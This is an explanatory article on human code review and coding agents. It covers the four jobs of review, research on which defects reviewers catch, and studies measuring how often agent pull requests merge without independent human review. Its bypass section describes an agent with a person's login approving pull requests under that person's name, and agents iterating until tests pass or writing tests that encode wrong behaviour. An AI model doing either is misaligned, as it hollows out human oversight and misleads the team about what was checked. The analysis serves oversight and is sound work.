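# What human code review catches that autonomous coding agents skip past

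## What is code review, and how can an agent's change get past it?

Code review is the practice of having someone, normally not the author, read and judge a software change before it joins the code that a team shares. Companies and open-source projects both do this, mostly on web platforms such as GitHub, which host code and record who proposed, discussed and accepted each change. Since 2025, many of those changes have come from coding agents, which are AI systems that plan, write and run code over many steps and can propose changes themselves. An agent's change can go through the same review as anyone else's, but it can also reach the shared code without a second person looking at it. This can happen in several ways, some of which look like ordinary review from the outside.

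### One change, from edit to merge

Suppose a web shop promises free delivery on orders from 50 euros, but a customer has had to pay for delivery on an order of exactly 50 euros. Ana, a developer, finds the line of code that checks whether the total is greater than 50 and changes it to check whether the total is at least 50. She works on a branch, a separate line of the code's history that leaves the shared version untouched. She also adds a test, a few lines of code that fill a basket with exactly 50 euros' worth of goods and fail if delivery costs anything. She saves her edits as a commit, a recorded step with a short message.

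Ana then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a change into a shared codebase, together with its description and discussion. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, its page shows the conversation, the commits, the results of automated checks and the diff. The reviewer sees the diff, which is the lines that the change adds, removes or alters. Ana's diff has one altered line and about a dozen new ones. The reviewer sees the rest of the shop's code only by looking for it.

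The automated checks (tests, builds and rule-based code analysis that run on a change without anyone reading it) all pass. Ben, a colleague, opens the diff and remembers that the invoicing code has its own copy of the delivery rule, so the basket would now show free delivery but the invoice would still charge for it. Ana's test could not have caught this because it only checks the basket. She adds a second commit, the checks run again, Ben approves, and Ana merges the change into the shared code. If the fault had been found only after the merge, the team could have reverted (undone) the change, but some customers would already have received the wrong invoice.

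Ana needed Ben's approval only if the project had set up its repository, which stores its code and history, to require it. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, administrators can require a certain number of approving reviews from people with permission to change the code, or from a designated owner of the affected files. With separate optional settings, they can make approvals lapse when the diff changes and require that the latest version be approved by someone other than the last person to push code.

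### From inspection meetings to online tools

In 1976 Michael Fagan formalised the code inspection, in which a group went through code line by line in long meetings. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, a 2013 study of Microsoft by Bacchelli and Bird, explains that inspections found defects but faded because they were cumbersome and everybody had to attend at the same time. Earlier research cited in the study found that scheduling took up a fifth of the duration of a traditional inspection. Researchers at Bellcore built a tool to shorten inspections, and many later review tools drew on its ideas. By 2013 Google, Facebook and Microsoft each had their own tool, and more than 40,000 developers had used Microsoft's. Bacchelli and Bird use the term "modern code review" for informal review that runs through such a tool and is part of regular work.

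Reviewers now read changes alone and at a time they choose. This takes little enough effort that even small, everyday changes can be reviewed, but there are no longer other people in the room who can see whether a reviewer has prepared. In an online tool, a reviewer approves a change with a click, which looks the same whether or not they read the code carefully.

### Four jobs

The Microsoft programmers Bacchelli and Bird surveyed ranked finding defects as their top reason for reviewing code, but their reviews were less about defects than they expected. One senior developer also listed insight into other people's code and better information sharing, along with support for the team's coding conventions. Together with the approval rules on platforms like GitHub, these reasons give code review four jobs, and Ana's change illustrates all four.

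- **Finding defects**: Ben notices that the invoice would still charge for delivery.
- **Knowledge transfer**, what authors and reviewers learn about the code, the project or the craft: Ana learns that the rule exists in two places.
- **Norm enforcement**, holding changes to a project's conventions, scope and standards of conduct: Ben asks her to move the figure 50 into the settings file, where the team keeps all its prices.
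- **Authorisation**, putting a second person's authority behind a change: Ana cannot alter what customers pay until Ben agrees.

The last of these is based on separation of duties, the rule that no one can both make a change and authorise it. It depends little on how well Ben reads code, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has still done this job if the decision was really his.

### What is different when an agent writes the change

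Suppose Ana hands the customer's complaint to a coding agent instead. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a large language model running in a loop with access to tools. The surrounding program sends the model the task. The model replies, often with a request to use a tool, for example to search the code, edit a file or run the tests. The program carries out the request, though some set-ups ask the user for permission first. It then adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again, and this repeats until the model indicates that the task is complete. The agent may then commit its work and open a pull request with a summary it wrote itself.

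Much of this resembles what Ana did. But an agent that can run the tests keeps revising until they pass, so Ben can learn little from passing tests about the cases nobody wrote a test for. The agent may also lack the information Ben happened to remember. Robbes and colleagues cite an observational study of 19 developers in which the main barrier to using an agent well was its lack of tacit knowledge about the project. Teams try to supply some of this knowledge in guidance files, which are written instructions the agent receives with its task, but these files contain only what someone thought to write down.

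Changes can also get past review when agents submit more than reviewers can read carefully. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) found a developer who had submitted 164 agent-written pull requests in three days, compared with 176 of the developer's own over three years. To review the agent's work as carefully as the developer's, reviewers would have had to do years' worth of reviewing in those three days.

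Finally, both the agent and the person who launched it are behind the change, and platforms differ in which of them they record. In the data analysed in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026), GitHub's Copilot agent and Cognition's Devin act through their own bot accounts, while OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code open pull requests through the account of the developer who launched them.

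### The routes of bypass

A bypass is any way for a change to enter the shared code without a person other than its author examining it. The simplest is to have no review at all. Since November 2021, GitHub has let projects require pull requests, for tracking or for running checks, without requiring review (*Require pull requests without requiring reviews*, 2021). If such a project also turns on automatic merging, a change can go in as soon as the last check passes. When a project does require review, GitHub exempts administrators by default, and an agent working through an administrator's account may inherit the exemption. Some agent code never becomes a pull request. Robbes and colleagues note that Claude Code's workflow did not include pull requests until 29 September 2025. Commits can also go straight to the main branch if the project permits it.

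Review by the launcher alone is harder to classify, because a person does read the change, perhaps with care. But Ana framed the task, and if she described the fault as a problem with the basket, she will probably judge the result by the basket and miss the invoice, as the agent did. A launcher should therefore be counted as an author rather than an independent reviewer. GitHub treats its own agent's launchers similarly. According to its *Review output from Copilot*, the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the change does not count towards the required number, and another reviewer must approve. This works because Copilot has its own account. When an agent acts through Ana's account, the platform records Ana as the author. Comments on agents' pull requests can also make it harder to tell whether a person has reviewed the change. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma,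 Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the comments people leave are instructions to an agent, for instance to fix a formatting error, which steer the work without necessarily assessing it.

A change can also pass with an AI as its only reviewer. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests by bots, including Copilot's own cloud agent. Days later, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a public preview in which Copilot's approval can count towards the approvals that a repository requires. The feature is off by default, administrators can limit it to certain files, and new commits cancel the approval. But a project that enables it and requires only one approval can now merge a change with no human reviewer and still formally follow its rule that every change needs approval.

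The remaining two routes leave what looks like a human approval. In one, an agent approves through a person's account. Many agents run commands on the user's machine, and an agent with Ben's login can do whatever Ben's account is allowed to do. If Ben falls behind on reviews and tells his agent to clear his queue, the agent approves Ana's pull request under Ben's name. This satisfies GitHub's rule, which checks whether the approving account has the right permissions.

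In the other, Ben clicks the button himself without reading. Reviewers did this long before agents existed, and it is very hard to detect from outside. Duma and colleagues tried to separate substantive feedback from procedural remarks such as "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me"), "done" and "thanks", but the two overlapped so much that they merged the categories. Even a written comment is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer studied the diff, and an approval without a comment is weaker evidence.

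### AI reviewers and self-review

An AI reviewer is an AI system that comments on, scores or approves a change that it did not write in the same session. Self-review is review of a change by the agent that wrote it, or by another copy of the same model. Teams commonly ask a fresh session of the model that wrote the code to review it. This fits both definitions, but it counts here as self-review.

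This is because a second reader is useful for knowing things the author doesn't, as Ben knew something that Ana did not. A new session starts without the earlier conversation, so it isn't tied to the earlier reasoning and may catch a slip that the first session had explained away. But both sessions run on the same trained network, so the second will tend to misread or overlook the same things in a piece of code. It brings no new knowledge unless someone gives it other information. Experiments are needed to show how many faults a fresh session catches in practice, and the label isn't meant to imply an answer.

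You can't reliably tell from product names which kind of review took place. When Copilot's reviewer examines a pull request from Copilot's agent, that is self-review if both use the same model and AI review if they use different ones. Products from rival companies may also share a model.

### The AIDev dataset

Much of what researchers know about agents' pull requests comes from AIDev, a public dataset of GitHub pull requests opened by five coding agents (Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code). *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a release with 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories and a cut-off of 1 August 2025. Most studies of review use a curated subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks for projects they like), because only that subset includes comments, reviews, diffs and a timeline of events.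 *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) draws on a later release with 2.7 million pull requests up to November 2025, and *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on one that runs to 31 March 2026.

AIDev contains only public code, so it can't show whether companies review agents' work differently from volunteer projects, as a company that sells software to banks may do. The curated subset covers December 2024 to July 2025, and the agents in it ran on models that their makers have since replaced. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) counts 21,799 pull requests from Codex, nearly two thirds of the subset, and 459 from Claude Code. An average across agents in these data therefore largely reflects Codex in its first months.

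To build the AIDev dataset, Li and colleagues searched for marks such as branch names beginning with "codex/", Devin's bot account, or a line crediting Claude as co-author. Users can switch off several of these marks, so some agent activity leaves no trace. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched commits and configuration files across more than 180 million repositories and concluded that a census of pull requests like AIDev misses 79% of the Claude Code adopters identifiable from commits.

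The same gap affects the human pull requests used for comparison. Horikawa and colleagues cite an analysis in which 5.0% of 6,618 pull requests labelled human contained explicit agent identifiers. In a separate check of 200, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found visible but unflagged AI authorship in 5.5%. Neither figure counts pull requests from people who used an agent on their own machine and removed the evidence. If hidden agent code resembles labelled agent code, its presence in the human group makes agents and humans look more alike than they are. Software cannot yet separate the two afterwards. Horikawa and colleagues stripped the signatures from commits and trained detectors to recognise agents' work, but only about a third of the commits that the best detector flagged carried an agent label.

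Records of review are also incomplete. Russo notes that the last merge or closure in the curated subset falls less than four hours after the last pull request opened, so slow reviews near the end of the period are missing. And people do some of their reading before a pull request exists. Robbes and colleagues observe that Codex changes tend to be revised privately before submission, whereas Copilot opens a draft early and revises it in public. On 20 October 2025, the merge rate was 86.6% for Codex and 63.2% for Copilot, but excluding drafts raised Copilot's rate to 93.1%. If a Codex pull request has no recorded review, it may be that nobody read it, or that the person who launched the agent read it line by line before opening the pull request.

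## Which defects does human review find, and which does it miss?

Ben caught the invoice fault because he happened to remember a second copy of the delivery rule. Reviewers find faults like this one, but most of their comments are about other things, and the faults they miss are much harder to count than the ones they report. Nearly everything researchers know about which faults reviewers find and miss comes from studies of people reviewing other people's code, published between 1976 and 2022, before coding agents were in common use.

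### What reviewers write about

Bacchelli and Bird compared what people at Microsoft wanted from review with what they got. They watched 17 developers and testers review a change that had just come in and interviewed each of them afterwards. They also sorted 570 comments from the company's review tool into categories and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers.

Finding defects was the top reason for reviewing code for 44% of the managers and 44% of the programmers. Yet only 78 of the 570 comments (14%) were about defects, making them the fourth most common of nine subjects. The most common subject, with 165 comments (29%), was improving code that already worked, by making it more readable, removing unused parts or following better practice. Questions and answers about the purpose of the change were second.

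The defects reviewers raised were mostly small. Of the 78 comments, 65 concerned logic, such as a wrong condition or a forgotten corner case, and five concerned security. Ana's original mistake, a "greater than" that should have been "at least", would have been typical. Managers and programmers had also hoped for comments on design, but these were rare.

Bacchelli and Bird attribute the gap to understanding. The programmers they surveyed said finding defects requires more understanding of a change than any other purpose of review, and far more than improving the code does. A reviewer can spot a misleading name from the diff alone, but has to know that the invoicing code has its own rule to notice that the invoice won't match the basket. Of those surveyed, 91% said unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said people who know the files give different feedback, mostly deeper and more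 detailed. One senior developer had often seen reviewers comment on formatting and miss a security problem in the same change.

The 14% is only a rough figure. Bacchelli and Bird used only discussion threads with at least two comments, so they left out any remark that an author fixed without replying. If authors tend to fix obvious mistakes without replying, the true share of defect comments is higher.

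### Functional and maintainability defects

*What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) gives a more detailed classification. It defines a functional defect as one that may make the system fail when the code runs. An evolvability defect, which later researchers also call a maintainability defect, makes the code less compliant with standards, more error-prone, or harder to understand and change.

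Mäntylä and Lassenius observed nine reviews at a company that makes engineering software and collected the results of 23 reviews by students. Excluding false alarms, maintainability defects made up 77% of what the professionals found and 85% of what the students found. The defect types in the table come from their study, and the examples are invented for Ana's shop.

| Type of defect | Example | Can a test reveal it? |
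|---|---|---|
| **Functional** | | |
| Logic | Delivery is free above 50 euros instead of from 50 euros | Yes, if it tries exactly 50 |
| Check | The basket accepts a quantity of minus three | Yes, if someone thinks of negative quantities |
| Resource | Each order opens a database connection and never closes it | Only if it runs long enough or counts connections |
| Interface | The basket passes cents to a function that expects euros | Yes, if it runs both parts together |
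| Timing | Two customers buy the last item at the same moment | Sometimes, because the fault depends on timing |
| Support | The shop is set to use the wrong version of a payment library | Yes, if the tests use the same settings |
| Larger defect | The basket has the new rule but the invoice does not | Yes, if someone wrote a test that compares them |
| **Maintainability** | | |
| Documentation | The free-delivery limit is in a variable named "x2" | No |
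| Visual representation | Inconsistent indentation hides where a condition ends | No |
| Organisation | The same delivery rule stands in two files | No, as long as the copies agree |
| Solution approach | Ana writes her own currency converter although the shop already has one | No |

No test can reveal a maintainability defect, because the program behaves the same with or without it. Other tools can fix some of these defects. Formatters, for example, fix most problems of visual representation, but these were only about a tenth of the maintainability defects in the 2009 data. More than half of the maintainability defects the professionals found were about structure, which covers the last two rows of the table. To spot a poor solution approach, a reviewer has to know a better one, and Mäntylä and Lassenius thought checklists and textbooks would help little with that.

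These defects cost money later. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite two experiments in which developers took 28% to 36% longer to add features and fix errors in a badly structured version of a program than in a well-structured version. A company that will maintain its software for ten years therefore gains more from finding these defects in review than one that delivers a program and never changes it.

Tests can catch the functional defects in the table, but only if someone has written the right test. The 77% comes from code that its developers had already tried out before review, so the reviewers saw only the faults that remained. In another set of reviews, where the code had passed only minimal acceptance tests, functional defects made up a larger share, and Mäntylä and Lassenius think the lighter testing is the likely reason. Three quarters is therefore a typical result for code that somebody has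 already tested, and a team with weak tests can expect its reviewers to find more functional defects.

Some review comments lead to no change, so counting comments can overstate what review achieves. In *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014) instead examined how code changed between submission and acceptance. Of more than 30 open-source projects that claimed to review their code, they found only two that reviewed every change, ConQAT (a tool for monitoring software quality) and GROMACS (a molecular simulator). They classified more than 1,400 changes made during review in these two projects. About three quarters again concerned maintainability, from 69% in GROMACS to 81% in one of two ConQAT samples.

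Beller and colleagues also found that 10–22% of the changes did not respond to any written comment, so a count of comments would leave them out. ConQAT's developers explained that authors had made almost all of these changes on their own initiative. The changes occurred only where the reviewer had also asked for something, which suggests that a request can prompt an author to reread the code and fix other things.

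None of these figures is weighted by severity. If a reviewer gets three variables renamed and catches one billing error, 75% of the review's findings count as maintainability issues, although the business owner would care mostly about the billing error.

### Share of comments and detection rate

Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015), in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, a two-page summary of a talk by three Microsoft engineers, reported that only about 15% of reviewers' comments indicate a possible defect. At least half concern maintainability. This agrees well with Bacchelli and Bird's 14%, although both figures come from the same company. But it doesn't support the title, because it is a share of comments:

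share of defect comments = comments about defects ÷ all comments

How good reviewers are at finding defects is a different fraction:

detection rate = defects found ÷ defects present

The share of review comments that are about defects can't be used to work out what share of the defects reviewers found. Suppose a team writes 400 comments on 100 changes, and 60 of them (15%) each point out a different real defect. Those 60 comments would cover 75% of the defects if the changes contained 80, but only 10% if they contained 600.

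The share can also change while detection stays the same. If a formatter makes 200 of those comments unnecessary, the share of defect comments doubles to 30%, but the reviewers find the same 60 defects.

The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* makes the same objection by analogy with smoking, which causes more than 80% of lung cancers even though only about 15% of smokers get lung cancer. The post adds that with four comments per review, more than half of all reviews would include one about a defect. That is slightly too high, because if each comment independently had a 15% chance of being about a defect, the proportion would be 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 48%, and lower if defect comments cluster in a few bad changes. Even so, a reviewer who raised a possible defect in a third of all changes would be doing useful work.

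Calculating a detection rate requires knowing how many defects the code contained, including those the reviewers missed. One way to estimate this is to count the defects found later, as Fagan did at IBM in 1976. According to Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do code review measures explain the incidence of post-release defects?*, his inspections found 82% of all the defects that were eventually found in the product. They found 38 defects per thousand lines of code, compared with 8 for unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite a later estimate by Boehm and Basili that reviews catch 60% of defects.

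Both percentages are probably too high because the totals exclude defects that nobody noticed. Fagan's figure also comes from formal group inspections, so it may not hold for one person reading a diff between other tasks.

The other way is to plant defects. *First Come First Served* (2022) put two unrelated defects into a five-file change, did not tell the participants about them, and recorded which ones each person found. The number of defects is then known, at least for the planted ones. But the participants review an unfamiliar change for a project they don't work on, so they lack the kind of knowledge that let Ben find the invoice fault. Such an experiment may therefore underestimate what a regular colleague would find. It may also overestimate it, because people who know they are in a study might read more carefully than they do on a busy afternoon.

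Most controlled experiments on review also compare ways of reviewing rather than estimate how much an ordinary review finds. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) lists several earlier ones. In one, turning review into a game made no difference to quality among 183 students. In another, 11 practitioners and students reviewed faster and found more bugs when they could see which other code a change affects. In a third, some of the 85 participants saw the comments of earlier reviewers. Such experiments are better evidence of what helps reviewers than of how many defects they normally catch, and there is no single detection rate for modern review that a team could apply to itself. The rate depends heavily on the kind of defect and on what the reviewer is looking for, and the clearest evidence of both comes from security research.

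### Security flaws

Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, compared security flaws that reviewers caught with ones they missed. Their data came from Chromium OS, the open-source version of Google's Chromebook operating system, between 2011 and 2019. To find the caught flaws, they searched the comments on 404,878 changes for 105 words such as "overflow" and "exploit", then read the results and confirmed 516 cases. To find the missed flaws, they traced security defects that the project fixed later back to 374 changes that reviewers had approved. The table shows some of the largest differences.

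| Kind of flaw | Caught in review | Missed in review |
|---|---|---|
| Using a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Not releasing memory or another resource | 71 | 4 |
| Race condition (processes interfere by using the same data at once) | 73 | 10 |
| Wrong calculation, for example of how much memory is needed | 65 | 17 |
| Missing or faulty check of input | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty control of who may do what | 8 | 58 |
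| Using a resource after releasing it | 3 | 62 |

Reviewers did best on flaws that are visible in a few lines. A call to a dangerous function appears in the diff, and anyone who knows the list of such functions can spot it. To see that a program uses memory after freeing it, a reviewer has to follow that memory through code that may span several files. Flaws in input checking often show only when someone runs the program with unusual data. For these, Paul and colleagues recommend automated methods, including fuzz testing, which feeds a program large amounts of random or malformed input.

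The researchers collected the 516 caught and 374 missed security flaws separately, so the ratio between them depends on how they searched and doesn't show that reviewers catch 58% of flaws. The comparison between kinds of flaw is more reliable, but the search may have affected it too. A reviewer who notices a race condition will probably write "race", which was one of the 105 search words, but one who asks for a missing check may not use any of them. Reviewers may therefore have caught more input flaws than the table shows.

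Paul and colleagues also found that the strongest predictor of whether reviewers caught the flaw was how many directories a change touched. The more it touched, the more likely reviewers were to miss the flaw. The odds of catching it were 4.55 times as high in a change that fixed a bug as in other changes. Reviewers also did better when they had often reviewed the same file before and when the review took longer. But those who had done the most reviews overall did slightly worse. The researchers suggest that these reviewers may have been tired of reviewing or had less time for each change.

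Reviewers can also miss a flaw that is entirely visible in the diff. In the experiment reported in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), participants reviewed a change that handled input incorrectly. One version let a user type text that the database would run as a command, a well-known attack called SQL injection. Another accepted a quantity without checking its limits. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) reports that several developers missed a well-known, easy-to-detect vulnerability, but many of them found it after the researchers told them it was there.

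This suggests the participants knew enough to recognise the flaw but weren't looking for it. However, the warning came with a second chance to read the code, and no comparison group read it twice without a warning. Some participants might have found the flaw on a second reading anyway.

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) gave 150 people a code change with two vulnerabilities: an error message that revealed sensitive information and an outdated encryption method. One group received no special instructions, and another was asked to concentrate on security. Two more groups got the same request and a checklist, either a general one based on guidance from the security organisation OWASP or a short one written for the flaws in that change. Asking people to look for security problems made them eight times as likely to detect the vulnerabilities. Neither checklist produced a significant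 further improvement.

If "eight times as likely" is a ratio of probabilities, people without the instruction found a vulnerability at most one time in eight, since no probability exceeds 100%. If it is a ratio of odds, which is how statistical models often express such effects, they may have done better. For example, multiplying the odds by eight would raise a detection rate of 20% to 67%. Either way, many people given an ordinary request for a review missed flaws they could have found.

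A team can easily copy this instruction, but it may not get the full effect. People who hear that researchers are interested in security can guess that there is something to find. Reviewers who see the same sentence at the top of every pull request don't get that hint, and they may soon stop noticing the sentence.

### Defects after release

If review removes defects, we might expect better-reviewed parts of a program to have fewer defects after release. McIntosh and colleagues examined this in a 2014 study, which they extended in 2016. They analysed two releases of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and one release each of two smaller projects. For each component, they measured review coverage and participation, for instance by counting the changes that only the author had approved, those that went through without discussion, and those that reviewers had approved faster than 200 lines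 an hour. They used regression models to test whether these measures helped explain the number of defects that users and developers reported after release.

The researchers found links between review practices and later defects, but not always the same ones in each release. The number of changes that only their author had approved was clearly related to later defects in Qt 5.0 but not in Qt 5.1. Rushed reviews were among the strongest predictors in Qt 5.1, but the researchers had dropped them from the Qt 5.0 model because they overlapped too much with other measures.

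Krutauz and colleagues repeated the analysis on the Qt data and extended it to six releases of Google's Chrome browser. They compared models with and without the review measures, using adjusted R², which indicates how much of the variation in defects between components a model explains. Removing the review measures lowered it from 0.62 to 0.61 in Qt 5.0 and from 0.66 to 0.64 in Qt 5.1. In Chrome, it fell by at most 0.02, and in four of the six releases it didn't change. Earlier defects, the size of the component and the number of people who had worked on it explained far more. In discussion with the researchers, McIntosh agreed that review measures were unlikely to explain more than these traditional ones.

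The measures are closely related. A large component has more authors, changes and reviews as well as more defects, so regression can't reliably separate the measures' effects on defects. Krutauz and colleagues therefore also used Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows connect variables that depend on one another. If you already know the values of the variables connected directly to defects, the others don't help you predict defects any better. In the network for all the data combined, the directly connected variables were earlier defects, component size and the number of occasional contributors. Review measures were connected to defects only through other variables.

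One exception was that changes without discussion were directly linked to defects in Qt 5.0 and in the two Qt releases combined. In Qt 5.0, directories with no such changes had a 5.6% chance of a defect after release, compared with 42.3% for those with two or more. This gap probably exaggerates the benefit of discussion, because a directory that people change often has more opportunities to collect both undiscussed changes and defects. The direct link also disappeared when the researchers added the Chrome data.

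The original link therefore mostly disappears once we account for other properties of the code. But review may still prevent many defects. If Ana's team knows that the invoicing code causes trouble, it will probably review changes to that code more thoroughly. Even if reviewers catch most of the faults, the invoicing code may still have more defects than the rest of the shop's code, and the data would then make thorough review look useless or even harmful. Krutauz and colleagues suspect that components with a history of defects attract larger review teams.

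The data also include little unreviewed code, because Chrome requires a review for every change. They mostly compare lighter review with heavier review, so they can't show how many more defects Chrome would have had if nobody had read the changes, which is the comparison that matters when an agent's work bypasses review.

### Do code reviews find bugs?

Czerwonka and colleagues claim less in their text than in their title, writing that reviews "often do not find functionality defects that should block a code submission". This is consistent with the other evidence, but it is weak evidence of how good reviewers are, since many changes have no such defect to find. In two of the three samples that Beller and colleagues studied, more than half of the tasks passed through review without any change to the code. The summary also doesn't explain how the engineers classified comments or decided which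 defects should block a change.

Their main concern was how much time review takes. They cited research showing that developers spend an average of six hours a week reviewing other people's changes, and that a change typically takes about 24 hours to get all its approvals. They wanted companies to find out where review is worth the time, not to abolish it.

In their own data, the developers who wrote the changes considered only 33% of comments useful when the reviewer had never seen that part of the code before, but about 67% by the reviewer's third review of it. Comments were also less useful when a change involved 20 files or more. Both findings fit the results from Chromium OS, where reviewers caught more security flaws in files they had reviewed before and in changes that touched fewer directories. In ConQAT, by contrast, the number of changes did not depend on who the reviewer was, but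 some of its developers had worked together for more than eight years.

To find more defects, a team should therefore keep changes small and choose a reviewer who already knows the files. Adding reviewers may help less. In the Chromium OS data, the number of people involved in a review had no significant effect on whether they caught the flaw.

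## How often is agent-written code merged without a human reading it?

Reading leaves no trace on GitHub, so researchers count comments and approvals. Depending on what they count, the share of agent changes without human review ranges from about one in eight to more than four in five. Agents started more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to company figures cited in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). The most detailed studies cover the agents of 2025 and early 2026, before most of that rise.

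### Pull requests without a human comment

Duma and colleagues sorted the 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev's curated subset, which ends in July 2025, by who reviewed them. They also compared agents' and people's pull requests in the repositories for which they had both.

| Pull requests | Total | No review | AI only | People only | People and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents', all repositories | 33,596 | 20,621 | 7,625 | 1,316 | 4,034 |
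| Agents', shared repositories | 9,616 | 2,781 | 3,939 | 552 | 2,344 |
| People's, shared repositories | 5,574 | 1,924 | 1,932 | 920 | 798 |

Adding the pull requests without any review to those that only an AI reviewed gives the share without visible human involvement:

- agents, all repositories: (20,621 + 7,625) ÷ 33,596 = 84%
- agents, shared repositories: (2,781 + 3,939) ÷ 9,616 = 70%
- people, shared repositories: (1,924 + 1,932) ÷ 5,574 = 69%

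In the same repositories, agents' pull requests were almost exactly as likely as people's to go without a human comment. The 84% figure is higher because the share was 90% in the other repositories. Much of that figure therefore reflects where agents were working, and it is weak evidence about whether people treat agents' code differently.

In the shared repositories, people were the only reviewers on 17% of human pull requests and 6% of agent pull requests. About a quarter of the human comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on human ones. Excluding those instructions and commands to other automated tools, people wrote 43 comments per 100 agent pull requests and 74 per 100 human ones. A single instruction to the agent is still enough to count a pull request as having human involvement.

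Duma and colleagues also included unmerged pull requests, so the 84% is not a share of merged code. Some of the unmerged pull requests had no comments because nobody wanted them.

### What happened after mid-2025

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) looked at merged changes and followed them for longer. They sampled 3,000 public repositories that had both agent and human pull requests, and retrieved 2,860 of them. The histories run to February 2026 and contain more than 2.5 million pull requests.

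In mid-2025, over half of the merged agent changes had no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to roughly 12%, close to the rate for human changes, which stayed at about 14% throughout. The median time from opening an agent change to merging it rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two to three hours by early 2026. For human changes, the median rose from about five hours to eight.

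The median project merged almost nothing without review in every month, whether the changes came from an agent or a person, so these averages don't describe a typical project. But 34% of the repositories with agent changes merged all of them unreviewed in May 2025, and 13% did in February 2026. *LGTM! Characteristics of Auto-Merged LLM-based Agentic PRs* (Branco, Canelas and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in the AIDev data. Repositories tended to merge either all agent changes automatically or none, and more mature ones tended to merge none. Maintainers merged agents' changes automatically more often than people's, but were cautious about those that deleted existing code. The automatically merged changes were smaller and more focused.

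Agarwal and colleagues think projects that skip some reviews choose which of agents' changes to review by how risky the changes look. In these projects, they found that no human reviewed 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their refactorings (changes to the structure of code that should not affect its behaviour) and 25% of their bug fixes. For human changes, the unreviewed share was between 8% and 14% for every type.

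If nobody reads an agent's tests, nobody knows what a passing test means. An agent could write a test that expects the wrong delivery charge, and a shop's automated checks would then pass the faulty code every time they ran. Tests look less risky than they are because customers never run them.

### Is the person who launched the agent a reviewer?

The fall to 12% says less about independent review than it seems to. Agarwal and colleagues count a change as reviewed even if its author is the only person in the review thread. For an agent's change, that usually means the developer who launched the agent. They also divided merged changes by who took part, calculated the shares for each project and averaged them:

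| People in the review thread | Agents' changes | People's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the launcher or author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If we treat the agent as Ana's tool and Ana as the author, only the last two rows count as independent review. They cover 25.4% of agents' changes (4.6 + 20.8) and 48.0% of people's (18.7 + 29.3), so agents' changes are independently reviewed about half as often.

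If the agent counts as the author, Ana's reading is independent review because she didn't write the code, and the share for agents becomes 40.1 + 4.6 + 20.8 = 65.5%. The share for people stays at 48.0%, because someone who comments on their own code is still its author. Under this definition, agents' code gets more independent review than people's, even though the data are the same.

Whether the launcher's reading should count as review depends on what the review is for. Ana can come fresh to the agent's code and notice a wrong condition. But she framed the task, so she brings the same blind spots to the review, and she can't be the second person who authorises the change. If launchers count as authors, as they do here, 74.6% of agents' changes in the average project bypassed review, compared with 52.0% of people's. The human baseline in public repositories is therefore low.

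Even the 40.1% may overstate how much reviewing launchers do, since a single remark in the thread is enough to put a change in that row. The improvement since mid-2025 came mostly from more changes getting some review. Agarwal and colleagues found only modest growth in the share of reviews involving anyone besides the launcher.

### Why the rates differ so much

Most of the gap between Duma's 84% and Agarwal's 12% for agents must come from which repositories the researchers chose and how they measured review. Progress between the two periods explains part of it, as Duma's data end when most merged agent changes still went unreviewed. But the human rates are almost as far apart, at 69% and 14%, and the human rate hardly changed over time.

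Silent approvals probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. Duma and colleagues classed every pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone had approved it. Agarwal and colleagues collected reviews as well as comments, so they probably counted a silent approval as a review. *The State of Code Review 2026*, published by Reviewsaur, which sells a review tool, found that 62% of approvals contained no text across 77,949 merged pull requests in 261 repositories.

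The 14% for human changes pools all merged changes, so busy projects dominate it. When each project counts equally, the figure is 30.5%, presumably because many small projects have one maintainer and no one else to review changes. The 34.5% for agents also counts each project equally, and it includes the early months when most agent changes went unreviewed.

Amplifying, which tracks coding agents' public activity, has more recent figures. It counts a change as reviewed only if a person other than the author reviewed it. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 44.3% of 230 merged agent changes from May and June 2026 had no such reviewer. For mid-July to mid-August, Amplifying (2026) gives 54.5% of 268. Both samples come from public repositories that belong to an organisation or have at least ten stars. The samples are small, and Amplifying was still adding agents and refining how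 it identifies their work, so the difference isn't good evidence of a rise. But the figures suggest that around half of agents' changes in such repositories were still merged without independent review, strictly defined, in the summer of 2026.

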